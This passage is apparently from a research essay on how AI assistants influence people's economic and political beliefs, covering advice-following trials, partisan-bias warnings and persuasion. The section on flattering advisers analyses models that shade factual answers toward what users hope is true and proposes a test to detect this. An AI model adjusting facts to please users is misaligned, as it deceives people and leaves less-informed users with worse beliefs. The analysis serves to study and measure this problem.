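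### Following advice without learning much

People can act on a model's advice without understanding the economics behind it. In July 2026, *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed roughly 4,000 Americans about inflation. One group learned the recent inflation rate, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

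Most people asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to spend less. This changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Their understanding of economic concepts, their explanations of inflation and their level of uncertainty stayed largely the same.

The experiment didn't test correction, since the assistant wasn't told to change anyone's beliefs, and people who want help with a budget may not want a lesson. Still, it shows that a change in behaviour is poor evidence of learning. The assistant also told nearly everyone to cut back, which may not suit every household, since one that expects prices to rise can have good reason to buy a car or a fridge sooner. If millions of people followed this advice at once, spending across the economy could fall.

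*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) found a similar willingness to act on a model's answers. In a trial of 2,302 people in Britain, some participants discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those, 75% later reported following its advice, but doing so did not improve their well-being.

If people follow a model this readily, a model that defers to economists could change what users do about a policy without helping them understand it. Those users would have no way to notice when the advice no longer applied. *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations*, a trial due to finish at the end of December 2026, should provide better evidence on understanding. It tests whether a chatbot can improve about 3,000 Americans' reasoning about how interest rates affect the economy,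 and compares a single exchange with a longer, structured conversation.

### When a model tells people what they want to hear

A model can't correct a belief if it avoids disappointing the person who holds it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) analyse this problem mathematically. They assume that an AI adviser knows more than the user about a fact that matters to the user, such as what a tariff will do to prices. The adviser values both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it has a reason to shade its answer towards what the user would like to be true.

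Flattery does harm even when the user recognizes it. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a tariff will raise prices by 1%, 3% or 5%, and the user hopes it will be harmless. If the adviser always subtracts one percentage point, it reports 0%, 2% or 4%, and a user who knows this can add the point back. But if it reports 2% whether the truth is 3% or 5%, the user can't tell which is correct. Egorov and Sonin find that sophisticated users correct for the predictable part of the flattery but still learn less, because the adviser's answers depend less on the facts.

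Users who underestimate how much an AI model flatters them do worse because they mistake the flattery for information. Their political preferences then shape their factual beliefs, and people with opposing politics move further apart. Better-informed users get more accurate and less slanted answers, so less-informed users, who most need correcting, would get the least help.

The distortion matters most when users doubt what they hope is true. If a voter likes tariffs but suspects that they raise prices, a flattering answer could remove that doubt. The same answer would do less harm to a voter who likes tariffs and already thinks they are harmless.

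These results follow from the assumptions, so they apply to a real model only to the extent that it tailors its answers to please users. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which encourages this to some degree. But in the Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory, its answers moved only slightly towards the user's party, so any such effect may be small at present.

Egorov and Sonin also suggest measuring this by varying a user's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately. Researchers could ask about the same tariff as a supporter who expects prices to jump, a supporter who doesn't, and two opponents who differ in the same way. The model's estimate of the price rise should be the same for supporters and opponents. If it is lower for supporters, the model is adjusting its facts to suit its users.

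What a user cares about may change which policy the model identifies as a good fit for her, but it shouldn't change the model's estimate of what the policy does. A company that wants to separate findings from values can test its model against this rule.

### Does taking sides cost a model its influence?

Supporters of neutrality worry that people will trust a model less if it takes sides, and so stop listening to it. The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment are the best evidence on this. Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Another group also read about political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were likely to dislike more.

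| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement (points) | Loss of persuasion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23 |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28 |

The stronger warning also cut the share of people who reversed their view from 34% to 22%. A general message that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect, so people seem to have reacted to the idea of bias against their own side. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. DiGiuseppe's *LLMs can Correct Economic Falsehoods When Perceived as Neutral* describes an earlier pilot with 500 Americans in which similar warnings also weakened the model's influence without removing it.

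The stronger warning also made people less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, and slightly less trusting of chatbots in general. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally to the warnings. But among people who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against them.

However, the experiment varied what people heard about the model, not whether the model took a side, so it shows that a partisan reputation makes a model less persuasive but not that correcting people gives it such a reputation. Correcting people might not do so, at least at first, since most of those who saw no warning still had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's political bias after it had argued against their beliefs for three rounds. Many corrections over several years, with politicians complaining about them, could have a different effect.

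The loss of trust also has to be large for silence to be the better policy. Suppose a partisan reputation makes each conversation with a model 28% less persuasive and leads people to have a fifth fewer of them. The model would still correct 0.72 × 0.8, or about 58%, as much as it would have with its reputation intact. A model that kept everyone's trust by leaving out the evidence would correct almost nothing. But a trusted model that reported the evidence without campaigning for it would correct more than the partisan one if its answers were more than about 58% as persuasive as the partisan model's were before it lost trust.

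An experiment could test whether a model needs to argue with people to correct a popular belief. Researchers could randomly assign people who believe in rent control to talk with a model that argues against them, one that reports the findings and leaves the value judgments to them, or one that discusses travel. A month later, they could ask everyone about rent control again, and also about a price cap that the conversations hadn't covered. If the people who only heard the findings did as well on these questions as those who faced an argument, companies would have little reason to make their models argue.
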